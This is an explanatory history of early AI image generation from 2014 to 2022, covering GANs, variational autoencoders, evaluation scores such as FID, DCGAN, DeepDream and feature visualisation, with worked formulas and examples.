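# Early milestones in AI-generated art, 2014–2022: GANs, DeepDream, neural style transfer, CLIP and text-to-image models

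## How a neural network makes a picture, and what came before 2014

AI-generated art is visual work that people make with machine-learning software. Most of that software relies on a generative model, which learns from example pictures and then produces new ones. Between 2014 and 2022, generative models went from producing blurry digits and faces to producing detailed pictures, short videos and 3D objects from a typed sentence. Researchers published the methods, artists soon started experimenting with them, and by the end of 2022 anyone with a web browser could use them.

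Computers made art long before 2014. Harold Cohen, a British painter at the University of California, San Diego, began work on his drawing program AARON in the late 1960s and wrote what he knew about drawing into it as explicit rules. Around 1990 the computer graphics artist Karl Sims wrote software that drew images from random mathematical formulas. A viewer picked favorites, and the program mutated and crossed their formulas to produce the next generation. Scott Draves brought this idea to the internet in 1999 with Electric Sheep, a screensaver that used home computers to jointly render animated fractals and let their owners vote on which ones should have offspring. In all three cases a person wrote the drawing procedure by hand, and the aesthetic choices came from the programmer's rules or the viewers' votes. The designers of a neural generative model write no drawing rules. They choose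 a network and a training goal, and the model learns the rest from examples, so code that produces faces when trained on photographs of faces will produce bedrooms if it is trained on photographs of bedrooms instead.

### Filters, layers and the 2012 result

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so an image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 196,608 numbers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into another. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights, and a large network has millions of them.

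The most important kind of network for pictures before 2020 is the convolutional network. It passes an image through layers of small filters, each a grid of weights, perhaps 7 by 7. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sum, after a step that sets negative values to zero, is called an activation, and it is large where the patch of image matches the filter's pattern. The network uses the same filter at every position, so if it can detect a vertical edge in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. Sharing filters also takes far fewer weights than connecting every pixel directly to every unit, as Maerten and Soydaner (2024) point out in *From paintbrush to pixel*. Pooling steps then shrink the resulting maps of activations, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and the next layer applies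 its own filters to the smaller maps.

In a network of stacked layers, the early layers respond to simple patterns and the later ones to whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced strong activations in five stacked layers of filters back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth had filters for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had filters for entire objects in many poses.

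Interest in these networks grew rapidly after a 2012 contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by the object they show. Entrants were given about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. A convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reached an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the revival to bigger labelled datasets, fast graphics processors and better ways to stop a network from memorising its examples. Their own network took about 12 days to train on a single graphics card. These networks only recognised pictures, but their activations described what a picture contains, and much of the AI art of the next ten years used those activations.

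### Changing the weights, changing the pixels

Training starts from random weights. The network processes a small batch of labelled pictures, and a formula, the loss, condenses its mistakes into one number. Calculus then gives the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The program moves every weight a small step the other way,

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient,

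and repeats this with fresh batches until the errors stop falling. A method known as backpropagation works backwards through the chain of arithmetic and finds all the millions of gradients in one pass.

Backpropagation does not have to stop at the weights. The pixels also feed into the arithmetic, so the same pass yields a gradient for each pixel, which tells the program how to alter the image in order to raise or lower some score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to turn an image classifier into a crude picture-maker. They took a trained network and froze it, so that no weight could change. They then started from a blank image, chose a class, and adjusted the pixels to make this quantity as large as possible:

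S(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S(I) is the network's score for the class on image I, and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. They used the raw score instead of the class probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and using it gave poor pictures. The result was a ghostly image that mixed several aspects of the class. Simonyan and his co-authors credited the basic idea to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues.

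Training changes a network's weights while the pictures stay fixed, whereas the procedure of Simonyan and colleagues changes the picture while the weights stay fixed. Most of the history that follows depends on this distinction. The procedure needs no dataset, so anyone who can download a trained network can try it. It is a poor way to make a believable photograph, because the program searches for any arrangement of pixels that earns a high score, and only the penalty term keeps the result close to a natural image.

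### Learning a distribution of images

Almost every possible grid of 196,608 numbers looks like television static, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs of faces. A model that learns the distribution of face photographs learns how likely each grid is. Sampling from the model means drawing a new grid at random according to those likelihoods. Each sample should look realistic, and the samples together should show the variety of the original photographs. A program that always returned the same stored photograph would meet only the first requirement.

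An autoencoder deals with so many numbers by finding a shorter description of the picture. It is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses the picture into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. Training adjusts both to minimise the squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. The space of all possible codes is called the latent space. Decoding a random code usually fails to produce a usable new picture with a plain autoencoder. Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models* that nothing in the training gives the latent space any order, so it has holes, and a code from one of the holes decodes to nonsense.

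The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in December 2013, closes the holes. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the program draws the actual code at random:

z = μ + σ × ε, with ε drawn from a standard bell curve.

All the randomness is in ε, so gradients can still pass through μ and σ to the encoder. The loss also has a second term, ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1 and grows as they move away from those values. This term pulls the codes of all the training pictures into one smooth cloud around zero. After training, the user discards the encoder, draws a code from the standard bell curve and decodes it. Neighbouring codes give similar pictures, so moving through the latent space gradually turns one face into another, an effect artists used heavily a few years later.

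But the pictures were blurry because the decoder was trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the code leaves open whether a strand of hair crosses a certain pixel, so that the correct value is 0 (black) half the time and 1 (white) the other half. If the decoder outputs 0 or 1, its squared error averages 0.5. If it outputs 0.5 (grey), the error is always 0.25. The decoder therefore learns to output grey, although the correct value is never grey. This happens at every uncertain pixel, so hair, fur and leaves blur. Shirvani derives this from the model's standard set-up, in which maximising the likelihood of the data amounts to minimising the squared distance.

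Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, avoided the problem in 2014 by replacing the fixed error formula with a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. Shirvani calls a later version of the autoencoder, whose codes come from a fixed learned list, a key ingredient in the success of diffusion models, the type of model behind the text-to-image systems of 2022.

### Scoring the results

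Image generators are harder to compare than classifiers because their pictures can't be checked against correct answers. The obvious method is to ask people to judge the pictures. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues paid online workers to tell real pictures from generated ones, and found that the results varied with the design of the task and the workers' motivation. Workers judged much more harshly when they got feedback on their mistakes.

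Their automatic substitute is the Inception score. It uses Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which turns a picture x into a list of class probabilities, p(y|x). A recognisable picture should give a confident list, with most of the probability on one class. A varied set of pictures should give an average list, p(y), that spreads over many classes. The score is

exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

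where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities lies from another. If a generator makes unmistakable cats half the time and unmistakable dogs the other half, it scores 2. If it makes only cats, it scores 1, however good the cats are. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the ceiling is 1,000.

Salimans and colleagues compared the Inception score with their workers' judgements, using pictures generated to resemble the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The workers correctly told real pictures from generated ones 78.7% of the time, but only 71.4% of the time when the generated pictures were limited to the top 1% by Inception score. They also warned that a model optimised directly for the score would learn to produce pictures that exploit the classifier. Ten years later, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) deliberately optimised a model this way in *Representation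 Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. It reached an Inception score of 660, compared with about 232 for real ImageNet photographs, but its pictures had obvious defects.

The Inception score has another weakness: it never compares the generated pictures with real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, to repair this. The program passes a set of real pictures through Inception and records 2,048 activations for each from a late layer. It computes the average of these lists, m₁, and their covariance matrix, C₁, which holds how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. It does the same for the generated pictures, usually 50,000 of them, to get m₂ and C₂. Then

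FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2√(C₁C₂) ),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the root is a matrix square root. This is the Fréchet distance, squared, between two bell-shaped clouds, and lower is better.

For example, a single activation might have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the real pictures, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 over the generated ones. The means contribute (3 − 0)² = 9. The variances are 1 and 4, so they contribute 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1. The FID is 9 + 1 = 10.

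Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and unrelated pictures. FID rose steadily as the damage increased, while the Inception score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell. FID became the field's standard measure.

FID is still the standard measure in 2026, but it no longer matches human judgement of the best generators. When Yang and colleagues trained generators directly on Fréchet distances, one reached an FID of 0.77, better than the 1.68 scored by real ImageNet photographs held out of the training set. The researchers then showed 17 participants unlabelled grids of nine pictures each, comparing either generated pictures with real ones or one generator with another. The participants cast 2,929 votes across both kinds of comparison, and they still preferred the real photographs to the generated pictures.

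FID scores can be misleading for several reasons. FID uses only averages and covariances, which very different collections can share. For example, an activation that is −1 for half the pictures and +1 for the other half has the same mean and spread as a standard bell curve, so the formula puts the distance between them at zero. The score also depends on the number of pictures. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored random sets of real ImageNet photographs against the full collection and got 4.13 for 10,000 photographs but 0.85 for 50,000. Inception is trained on object labels, which rewards it for ignoring fine texture. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, found a generator whose FID of 1.48 was about the same as the 1.49 of a second set of real photographs, although their own texture measure placed it about nine times as far from the reference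 pictures as that second set. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) lists resizing methods and JPEG compression among the things that change the score, sometimes improving it when the pictures have got worse.

FID also depends on which real pictures are used for comparison. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran one text-to-image model at settings from quick and rough to slow and careful. As the pictures got better, FID improved when measured against two collections of faces but got worse against three collections of mixed subjects. An automatic preference model judged the quality, so this is weaker evidence than a human vote.

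These problems matter less for the years up to 2022, because generators did not yet match real photographs. Xu and colleagues list published ImageNet FID scores of 6.95 for a leading GAN of 2019, 4.59 for a diffusion model of 2021 and 2.30 for a GAN of 2022. Gaps of several points probably did reflect better pictures, but gaps of a few tenths may reflect little more than the choices above. Comparisons between families of models need particular care. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by George Stein and colleagues in which FID rated diffusion models' faces lower than human viewers did.

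## 2014–2015: generative adversarial networks and their first pictures

Before 2014, image generation was hard because the probabilities of images were hard to compute. A model that assigns every image a score can turn the scores into probabilities only by dividing each one by the sum of the scores of all possible images. Even a 28 by 28 grid of black or white pixels has 2^784 possible images, roughly 1 followed by 236 zeros, and no computer can add up that many scores.

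Boltzmann machines, a leading type of deep generative model in the late 2000s, avoided computing the sum by using Markov chains. The program starts from an image and changes it at random, repeatedly, until the result counts as a fair sample. As Goodfellow (2016) explains in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, this can take very long, and there is no clear way to check whether the chain has run long enough. Other models avoided the sum by producing an image one number at a time, which is slow. Variational autoencoders needed only one step, but their pictures were blurry.

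GANs came out of an argument in a Montreal bar in May 2014. Ian Goodfellow, who was finishing a doctorate there, told the story to Bauman (2025) in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. Some fellow students wanted to judge a generator's images by statistics: the average brightness, the correlation between every pair of pixels, and the product of every three. An image of 1,000 pixels contains about 166 million sets of three, and Goodfellow worked out that the program would never fit on a graphics card. He suggested letting a second neural network learn which features to check. The students objected that training one network was hard enough. Goodfellow went home and reused code from an earlier project, and his first attempt produced recognisable handwritten digits after about two minutes of training.

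### Two networks and one formula

In June 2014, *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which Goodfellow and seven co-authors wrote in two weeks, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

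A single quantity measures how well the discriminator is doing:

V(D, G) = average over real images x of log D(x) + average over latent codes z of log( 1 − D(G(z)) )

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase V and the generator's weights to decrease it. This is a minimax game, written as min over G, max over D, of V(D, G). V reaches its maximum of 0 if D gives 1 to every real image and 0 to every generated one. If D gives ½ to every image, V is 2 log ½, or about −1.386 (all logarithms here are natural).

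The program repeats three steps:

1. It draws a batch of latent codes, turns them into images, and draws an equal number of real images.
2. It moves the discriminator's weights a small step in the direction that raises V.
3. It draws fresh latent codes and moves the generator's weights a small step in the direction that lowers V.

The algorithm allows several discriminator steps for each generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues used one, the cheapest choice.

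Step 3 uses pixel gradients, as Simonyan and colleagues did to draw pictures with a frozen classifier. Backpropagation runs through the discriminator, whose weights stay fixed during this step, to the pixels of the generated image, and then into the generator's weights. The generator never receives a real image and learns about the training data only through these gradients. Training against a discriminator also removes the variational autoencoder's incentive to make uncertain pixels grey, because the discriminator can learn that real photographs don't have grey there.

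The formula works poorly early in training, when the generated images are obviously wrong. D is then close to 0 for all of them, and log(1 − D) hardly changes when the images improve a little. The discriminator computes D by squashing a raw score s into the range from 0 to 1, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D. At D = 0.01, the gradient reaching the generator therefore has a strength of 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.99 at the same point, 99 times as strong. The equilibrium of the game stays the same. Goodfellow later described this version as a heuristic, motivated only by the aim of giving each network a strong gradient when it is losing.

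Schmidhuber (2019) argues that GANs are an application of his 1990 "artificial curiosity", in which one network produces outputs, another predicts their effects, and each minimises what the other maximises. He also argues that his predictability minimization of the 1990s was a minimax game. The 2014 paper had already distinguished GANs from predictability minimization on three grounds: in predictability minimization, the competition between networks only supplements another task, it compares single numbers, whereas a GAN passes a whole image from one network to the other, and it is not a minimax game. Schmidhuber disputes the third.

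### Why the optimum is a match

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, the game has only one solution, in which the generator exactly reproduces the distribution of the training data.

The proof starts by holding the generator fixed and finding the best discriminator. For a given image x, let p be its probability among real images and q its probability among generated ones. The image contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives

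D*(x) = p / (p + q).

An image that is equally likely under both distributions gets ½, and one that the generator never makes gets 1.

Putting D* back into V leaves a criterion that depends only on the generator:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from p to m and from q to m, where m = (p + q)/2 is the midpoint of p and q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. So C(G) has a minimum of −log 4, about −1.386, and reaches it only then, when D* is ½ everywhere.

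They also showed that training reaches that point if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the program can adjust the probabilities q directly. Real training satisfies neither condition. It adjusts the weights of a network of limited size, and they acknowledged that "the proofs do not apply" there. They justified the approach by the good record of neural networks elsewhere.

### Cats, dogs and mode collapse

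Suppose that half of the real images are cats and half are dogs, and that the generator makes only cats, perfectly. For cats p is ½ and q is 1, so the best discriminator gives them ½ ÷ 1½ = ⅓. For dogs p is ½ and q is 0, so it gives them 1. The criterion is

½ log ⅓ + ½ log 1 + log ⅔ = −0.5493 + 0 − 0.4055 ≈ −0.955.

That is worse than the optimum of −1.386, so in theory the generator can improve its score by adding dogs until they make up half of its output.

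But training updates the generator against the current discriminator instead of comparing the two criteria. That discriminator gives ⅓ to cats and 1 to dogs, so the generator's best move is to turn every latent code into a dog, and it goes from producing only cats to producing only dogs. Once the discriminator adjusts, it gives 1 to cats and ⅓ to dogs, and the gradient points back to cats. This cycle can continue indefinitely without the generator ever producing both.

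Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it could happen if the generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator. It is usually called mode collapse, a mode being a cluster of similar images. In the 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow attributed it to the order of minimising over G and maximising over D. The proof concerns min over G of max over D, in which each generator is judged against the best discriminator for it. In the reverse order, max over D of min over G, the discriminator is fixed, and the generator does best by mapping every code to the one image with the highest D. Alternating small steps do not clearly favour either order, and in practice they often behave like the second. Complete collapse is rare, and more often a generator repeats the same colours or textures, or makes several views of the same dog.

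The lack of variety in GAN pictures, known as collapse, seems to come from the training procedure. Goodfellow had once thought that the Jensen–Shannon divergence explained both this and the pictures' sharpness. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single bell curve to data with several clusters. Minimising that divergence produced a curve that fitted one cluster well and ignored the rest, while maximising the likelihood of the data produced a broad curve that also covered the empty space between clusters. Goodfellow changed position because GANs trained on an approximation to maximum likelihood were still sharp and still collapsed. Why the pictures are sharp remained, in Goodfellow's words, "not entirely clear".

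A toy game from the same tutorial shows how two networks can fail to settle. One player adjusts x to minimise xy, while the other adjusts y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, but if both players follow their gradients in tiny steps, the point (x, y) circles it forever at a constant distance. With larger steps, the point spirals outwards.

By 2016 researchers had two partial remedies for mode collapse. Minibatch features, from Salimans and colleagues, let the discriminator compare an image with others in its batch, so it can detect when the generator is producing near-identical pictures. Unrolled GANs compute the generator's gradient through several future updates of the discriminator, and in small tests ten or fewer updates noticeably reduced mode collapse. The second network was still a burden. Goodfellow told Bauman in 2025 that the students' objection in the bar explains much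 of why GANs are no longer the state of the art, although many image generators still use adversarial training as one component.

### First results and a doubtful score

Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10, the Toronto Face Database and MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits. They printed random samples rather than the best ones, with the closest training images alongside to show that the network had not memorised its examples. They claimed only that the pictures were competitive with those of existing methods.

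A GAN does not provide a way to calculate the probability of a given image, so researchers compared it with rival models using a Parzen window estimate. They generated many images, centered a small bell curve on each, and averaged the curves into one probability distribution. The score was the average log-probability that this distribution gave to real test images, and higher is better.

| Model | Digits | Faces |
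|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 | 1909 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 | 2110 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 | 1890 |
| GAN | 225 | 2057 |

The GAN ranked first on digits and second on faces by estimated likelihood. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors cautioned that the estimate had fairly high variance and worked badly for data with many dimensions, though they knew of no better method.

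Theis and colleagues ran the test on real MNIST digits, treating them as if they were a model's output, and the digits scored 243. A crude model based on k-means, a method that sorts images into groups and represents each group by its average, scored 313. Since the test ranked group averages above real digits, the GAN's 11-point lead over its nearest rival means very little.

Even an exact log-probability would not show whether a model makes good pictures. Theis and colleagues imagine mixing an excellent model with a source of noise, so that 99% of the output is noise. The mixture's log-probability for any image drops by at most log 100, or 4.61, while the gaps between models of CIFAR-10 images can be in the thousands, so the mixture would score almost as well as the excellent model. They also found that looking up the closest training image is a weak check, because shifting a picture by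 two pixels was enough to change which training image counted as closest. The Inception score and FID were later designed to address these problems.

### Choosing what to draw

The first GANs offered no control over the subject of a picture. In November 2014 Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed a label y into both networks, which changes the formula to

V(D, G) = average of log D(x | y) + average of log( 1 − D(G(z | y) | y) ).

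The discriminator needs the label as well, because otherwise it would accept a convincing 3 even if the user had asked for a 7. Real examples never pair a 3 with the label "7", so a discriminator given the label can easily detect the mismatch.

The conditional GAN produced rows of digits in the requested class, but its Parzen score was 132, well below the plain GAN's 225. Mirza and Osindero presented it as a proof of concept and called the results "extremely preliminary". They also used the idea to generate words from photographs. For a photo its owner had tagged "water, river", the network generated words including "creek", "lake" and "rocky". Later researchers replaced the label with a caption, which led to the first text-to-image GANs.

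Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that using labels in any form almost always made the generated pictures look dramatically better. He suggested that labels might help the optimisation, or might only steer the pictures towards features that human vision picks up on, without making the model more accurate.

### From coarse to fine

The next problem was size. Most earlier neural models had produced convincing samples only on simple data such as digits, and attempts to build larger GANs out of convolutional networks had failed. In *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) split image generation into stages. A Laplacian pyramid stores an image as a tiny version plus a series of corrections. To build one, a program repeatedly halves the image's resolution, enlarges each smaller version, and records the detail missing from the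 enlargement.

Their system, LAPGAN, generates these parts in reverse. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary GAN makes an 8 by 8 image. The program enlarges it into a blurry picture, and a conditional GAN, with the blurry picture as its label, generates the missing detail:

new image = enlarged image + G(z, enlarged image)

The next stage does the same at a larger size. Denton and colleagues trained each stage separately, so no discriminator evaluated a finished picture as a whole, a tradeoff they acknowledged.

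Fifteen volunteers looked at CIFAR-10 pictures for between 50 milliseconds and 2 seconds each and said whether they were real or generated, making about 10,000 judgements in all. They judged around 40% of the pictures from the label-conditioned LAPGAN to be real, against 10% or less for a plain GAN and more than 90% for real photographs. The test used few people and very small pictures, but the gap between the two models is wide, and it is better evidence than any Parzen score. LAPGAN also made 64 by 64 pixel scenes of towers, bedrooms and church fronts, though each one started from a real photograph shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

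### DCGAN

In November 2015 Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that one convolutional generator could produce a 64 by 64 picture in a single pass. They described earlier GAN pictures as noisy and incomprehensible, and LAPGAN's objects as wobbly because each stage added noise of its own. Their design, DCGAN, came out of a long search through possible networks, and they reduced it to a few rules:

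- Use no pooling. The discriminator shrinks its maps with filters that move more than one pixel at a time, and the generator enlarges them with the reverse operation, so both learn how to resize.
- Use batch normalisation, which rescales the input of each unit to mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of images.
- Remove the fully connected hidden layers, in which every unit connects to every other.
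- In the generator, set negative activations to zero, except in the output layer, which uses a function (tanh) that keeps values between −1 and 1.
- In the discriminator, shrink negative activations to a fifth of their size instead of removing them, so that some gradient always gets through.

Batch normalisation mattered most. Without it, deep generators did not begin to learn and collapsed to a single output. Using it in every layer made the samples oscillate, so Radford and colleagues left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first. A year later, Goodfellow illustrated a side effect of the technique. When batches are small, all the images in one batch can come out orange and all those in the next green.

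The DCGAN generator starts from 100 random numbers, arranges them into a small grid with many channels, and enlarges the grid four times. Radford and colleagues trained it on a little over 3 million bedroom photographs from the LSUN scene collection, after removing about 275,000 near-duplicates. It produced recognisable bedrooms with beds, windows and lamps, although the same noisy texture recurred in places such as the baseboards.

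The researchers did not think the network had simply memorised photographs, because it already produced bedrooms after a single pass through the data at a small learning rate. They also moved in small steps from one random code to another in the latent space and generated an image at each step. Every image looked like a plausible bedroom, and in one sequence a wall without a window gradually gained a huge one. They took this as further evidence, since a network that had stored separate photographs would be expected to jump between them.

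They also looked for the part of the generator that draws windows. After marking 52 windows by hand in 150 generated images, they fitted a simple classifier to find which activations were linked to windows, then switched off the 200 feature maps it identified. The new bedrooms mostly had no windows, and doors or mirrors often took their place. The general layout stayed the same, with some loss of quality.

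The best-known result is arithmetic on latent codes. Researchers working on language had found that in a good word embedding, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Radford and colleagues tried the same with a DCGAN that they had trained on about 350,000 faces cropped from web images:

z(man with glasses) − z(man without glasses) + z(woman without glasses) → woman with glasses

A single code for each concept gave unstable results, so they averaged the codes of three generated faces. Doing the same arithmetic on the pixels produced only a noisy overlap of faces. They also averaged the codes of faces looking left and of faces looking right, and used the two averages to get a "turn" direction that rotated other generated heads when added to their codes. The paper shows examples but does not measure how often the arithmetic fails. Its design rules did not eliminate training instability,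 since some filters still collapsed into a single oscillating pattern in longer runs. Photographic quality at larger sizes came only with BigGAN and StyleGAN, at the end of the decade.

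## 2015–2017: DeepDream and neural style transfer

The GANs of 2015 needed a dataset and a long training run to make pictures about 64 pixels wide. Two other methods from that year, DeepDream and neural style transfer, turned ordinary photographs into large, detailed and often strange pictures, using networks trained only to recognise objects. Both methods keep the network fixed and change the pixels, as Simonyan and colleagues had done in 2013. DeepDream exaggerates the patterns that a network detects in a photograph, while neural style transfer repaints a photograph in the colours and textures of a painting.

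### How DeepDream works

DeepDream began as a side project of Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich whose job was to keep spam and pornography out of search results. According to *DeepDream*, by the historian of science Arthur I. Miller, Mordvintsev wrote the code in the small hours of 18 May 2015 and tried it on a photograph of a cat. The result was a "nightmare beast" with two sets of eyes on its head and another on its haunches. He posted it on an internal Google site, expecting nobody to notice for a while, but it was still afternoon in California and the pictures spread through the company. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described the method publicly on 18 June. Their second post, *DeepDream* (2015), released the code on 1 July.

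Simonyan and colleagues had picked a class, such as "goose", and raised its score. Mordvintsev picked a whole layer in the middle of the network and raised all of its activations together, whatever they happened to be. The program repeats four steps:

1. It runs the photograph through the frozen network as far as the chosen layer.
2. It computes a score, S = ½ Σ a², where the sum runs over every activation a in that layer.
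3. It runs backpropagation down to the pixels, which gives the gradient of S for each pixel.
4. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises S.

As a formula, step 4 is

x ← x + η × ∂S/∂x,

where x is the image and η the step size. Researchers still use this rule unchanged, for instance in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025).

The effect comes from squaring each activation in the score. The derivative of ½a² is a, so the program pushes each activation in proportion to its current size. Mordvintsev and his co-authors summed up the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" Suppose a patch of cloud gives an activation of 6 in a filter for birds and 2 in a filter for fish. The push towards a bird is then three times as strong. Each step makes the patch look slightly more like a bird, which widens the gap between the two activations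 and makes the next push more lopsided. After enough steps, a detailed bird appears in the cloud.

The basic procedure gives noisy pictures, and the released notebook, copied in Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, adds some tricks. Before each step, the program shifts the image horizontally and vertically by random amounts of up to 32 pixels, and it shifts it back afterwards. This keeps patterns that raise the score only at one exact position from building up. The program also divides the gradient by its average size, so pixels change by an average of 1.5 on the 0–255 scale at every step, regardless of the gradient's strength.

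The most important trick is to work at several sizes, which the notebook calls octaves. Filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so at a single size all the invented patterns come out equally large. The notebook uses four sizes, each 1.4 times the one before, so a photograph 1,024 pixels wide starts at about 373 pixels, then goes to 522, 731 and 1,024. At each size the program takes ten steps and subtracts the original photograph to isolate the invented detail. It then enlarges that detail and adds it to the next larger copy of the original. A dog's head 100 pixels wide at the smallest size ends up about 274 pixels wide, and the later rounds put smaller eyes and snouts inside it. According to a tutorial by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the output without octaves is noisy, low in resolution and uniform in grain.

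The DeepDream notebook can also repeatedly zoom in on its output by 5% and process it again, which makes an endless video. After some rounds the original photograph no longer matters, so random noise works just as well as a starting point.

### Strokes, dogs and dumbbells

The look of the result depends mainly on the chosen layer. Early layers respond to simple patterns and later ones to whole objects, so raising the activations of a low layer covers the photograph in strokes and simple ornament, while raising those of a high layer brings out eyes, faces and animals. Dogs dominate because the network learned from ImageNet, where, by Miller's count, 118 of the 1,000 classes in the contest set, about 12%, are dog breeds. The photograph also affects what appears. Mordvintsev and colleagues noticed that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and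 birds and insects appeared among leaves.

Some patterns came up far more often than others, and the notebook's users could not easily avoid them. The notebook lets users steer the result with a second "guide" picture. The program matches each position in the chosen layer with the most similar position in the guide and pushes the activations towards that match, so a guide photograph of flowers brings out flower-like detail. Users can also swap in a network trained on different pictures.

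Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted to check whether a network had learned the right features. A fork, they wrote, needs a handle and two to four tines, but its colour and angle don't matter. A network can score well on a test while relying on something that merely tends to appear beside forks. To look for such mistakes, they started from noise and changed the image to raise the network's score for one class at a time, requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in real photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it, though they did not report checking. Whatever the cause, the pictures revealed a fault that an accuracy figure would have hidden.

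This research became known as feature visualisation. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert applied the method to single filters instead of whole layers. They found that unconstrained optimisation mostly produces high-frequency noise that activates the filter but means nothing to a person, so every useful method needs some constraint. Some methods penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, and others shift, rotate or rescale the image at random. The strongest constraint is a generative model that allows only realistic images, but then it is hard to tell what came from the network and what from the generative model.

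They also showed that a single picture can mislead. One filter's picture suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several pictures optimised to differ from each other, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the filter showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another filter responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggested to them that single filters may be the wrong unit to study. Four months later, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, linked such pictures to the network's decisions, for example by showing that detecting a floppy ear raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

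Feature visualisation is still an active research tool, but the older recipes work badly on newer networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that they produce repetitive patterns that get harder to read as models grow. Instead of maximising activations, its method adjusts an image until the activations are distributed like those of real photographs, using a matching step from style transfer research. This method also struggles with complicated spatial arrangements. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the concern that constraints designed by hand may bias the pictures. Many researchers now look up the real images that activate a feature most strongly. That also has limits, because features in early layers often respond to only one or two small patches of an image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025)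 therefore displays the patches instead.

### DeepDream as art

DeepDream reached a far larger audience than feature visualisation did. An article on the website of Gray Area, a San Francisco arts foundation, credits it with hundreds of follow-up stories and dozens of image generators. Anyone with some programming skill could run the notebook on a photograph, and Google encouraged people to post the results under the tag #deepdream. Tyka's *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (2016) lists Memo Akten, Amanda Peterson, Samim Winiger, Kyle McDonald and Gene Kogan among the artists who started experimenting immediately.

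Google and the Gray Area foundation exhibited 29 works on 26 February 2016 and auctioned them to benefit the foundation. The highest price was $8,000, for Akten's *All watched over by machines of loving grace: Deepdream edition*, which started from a Google Maps satellite view of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Akten's page on the work, *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), argues that internet companies and governments fund progress in machine learning because they want to automate surveillance, so Akten was using Google's own tool to criticise companies like Google.

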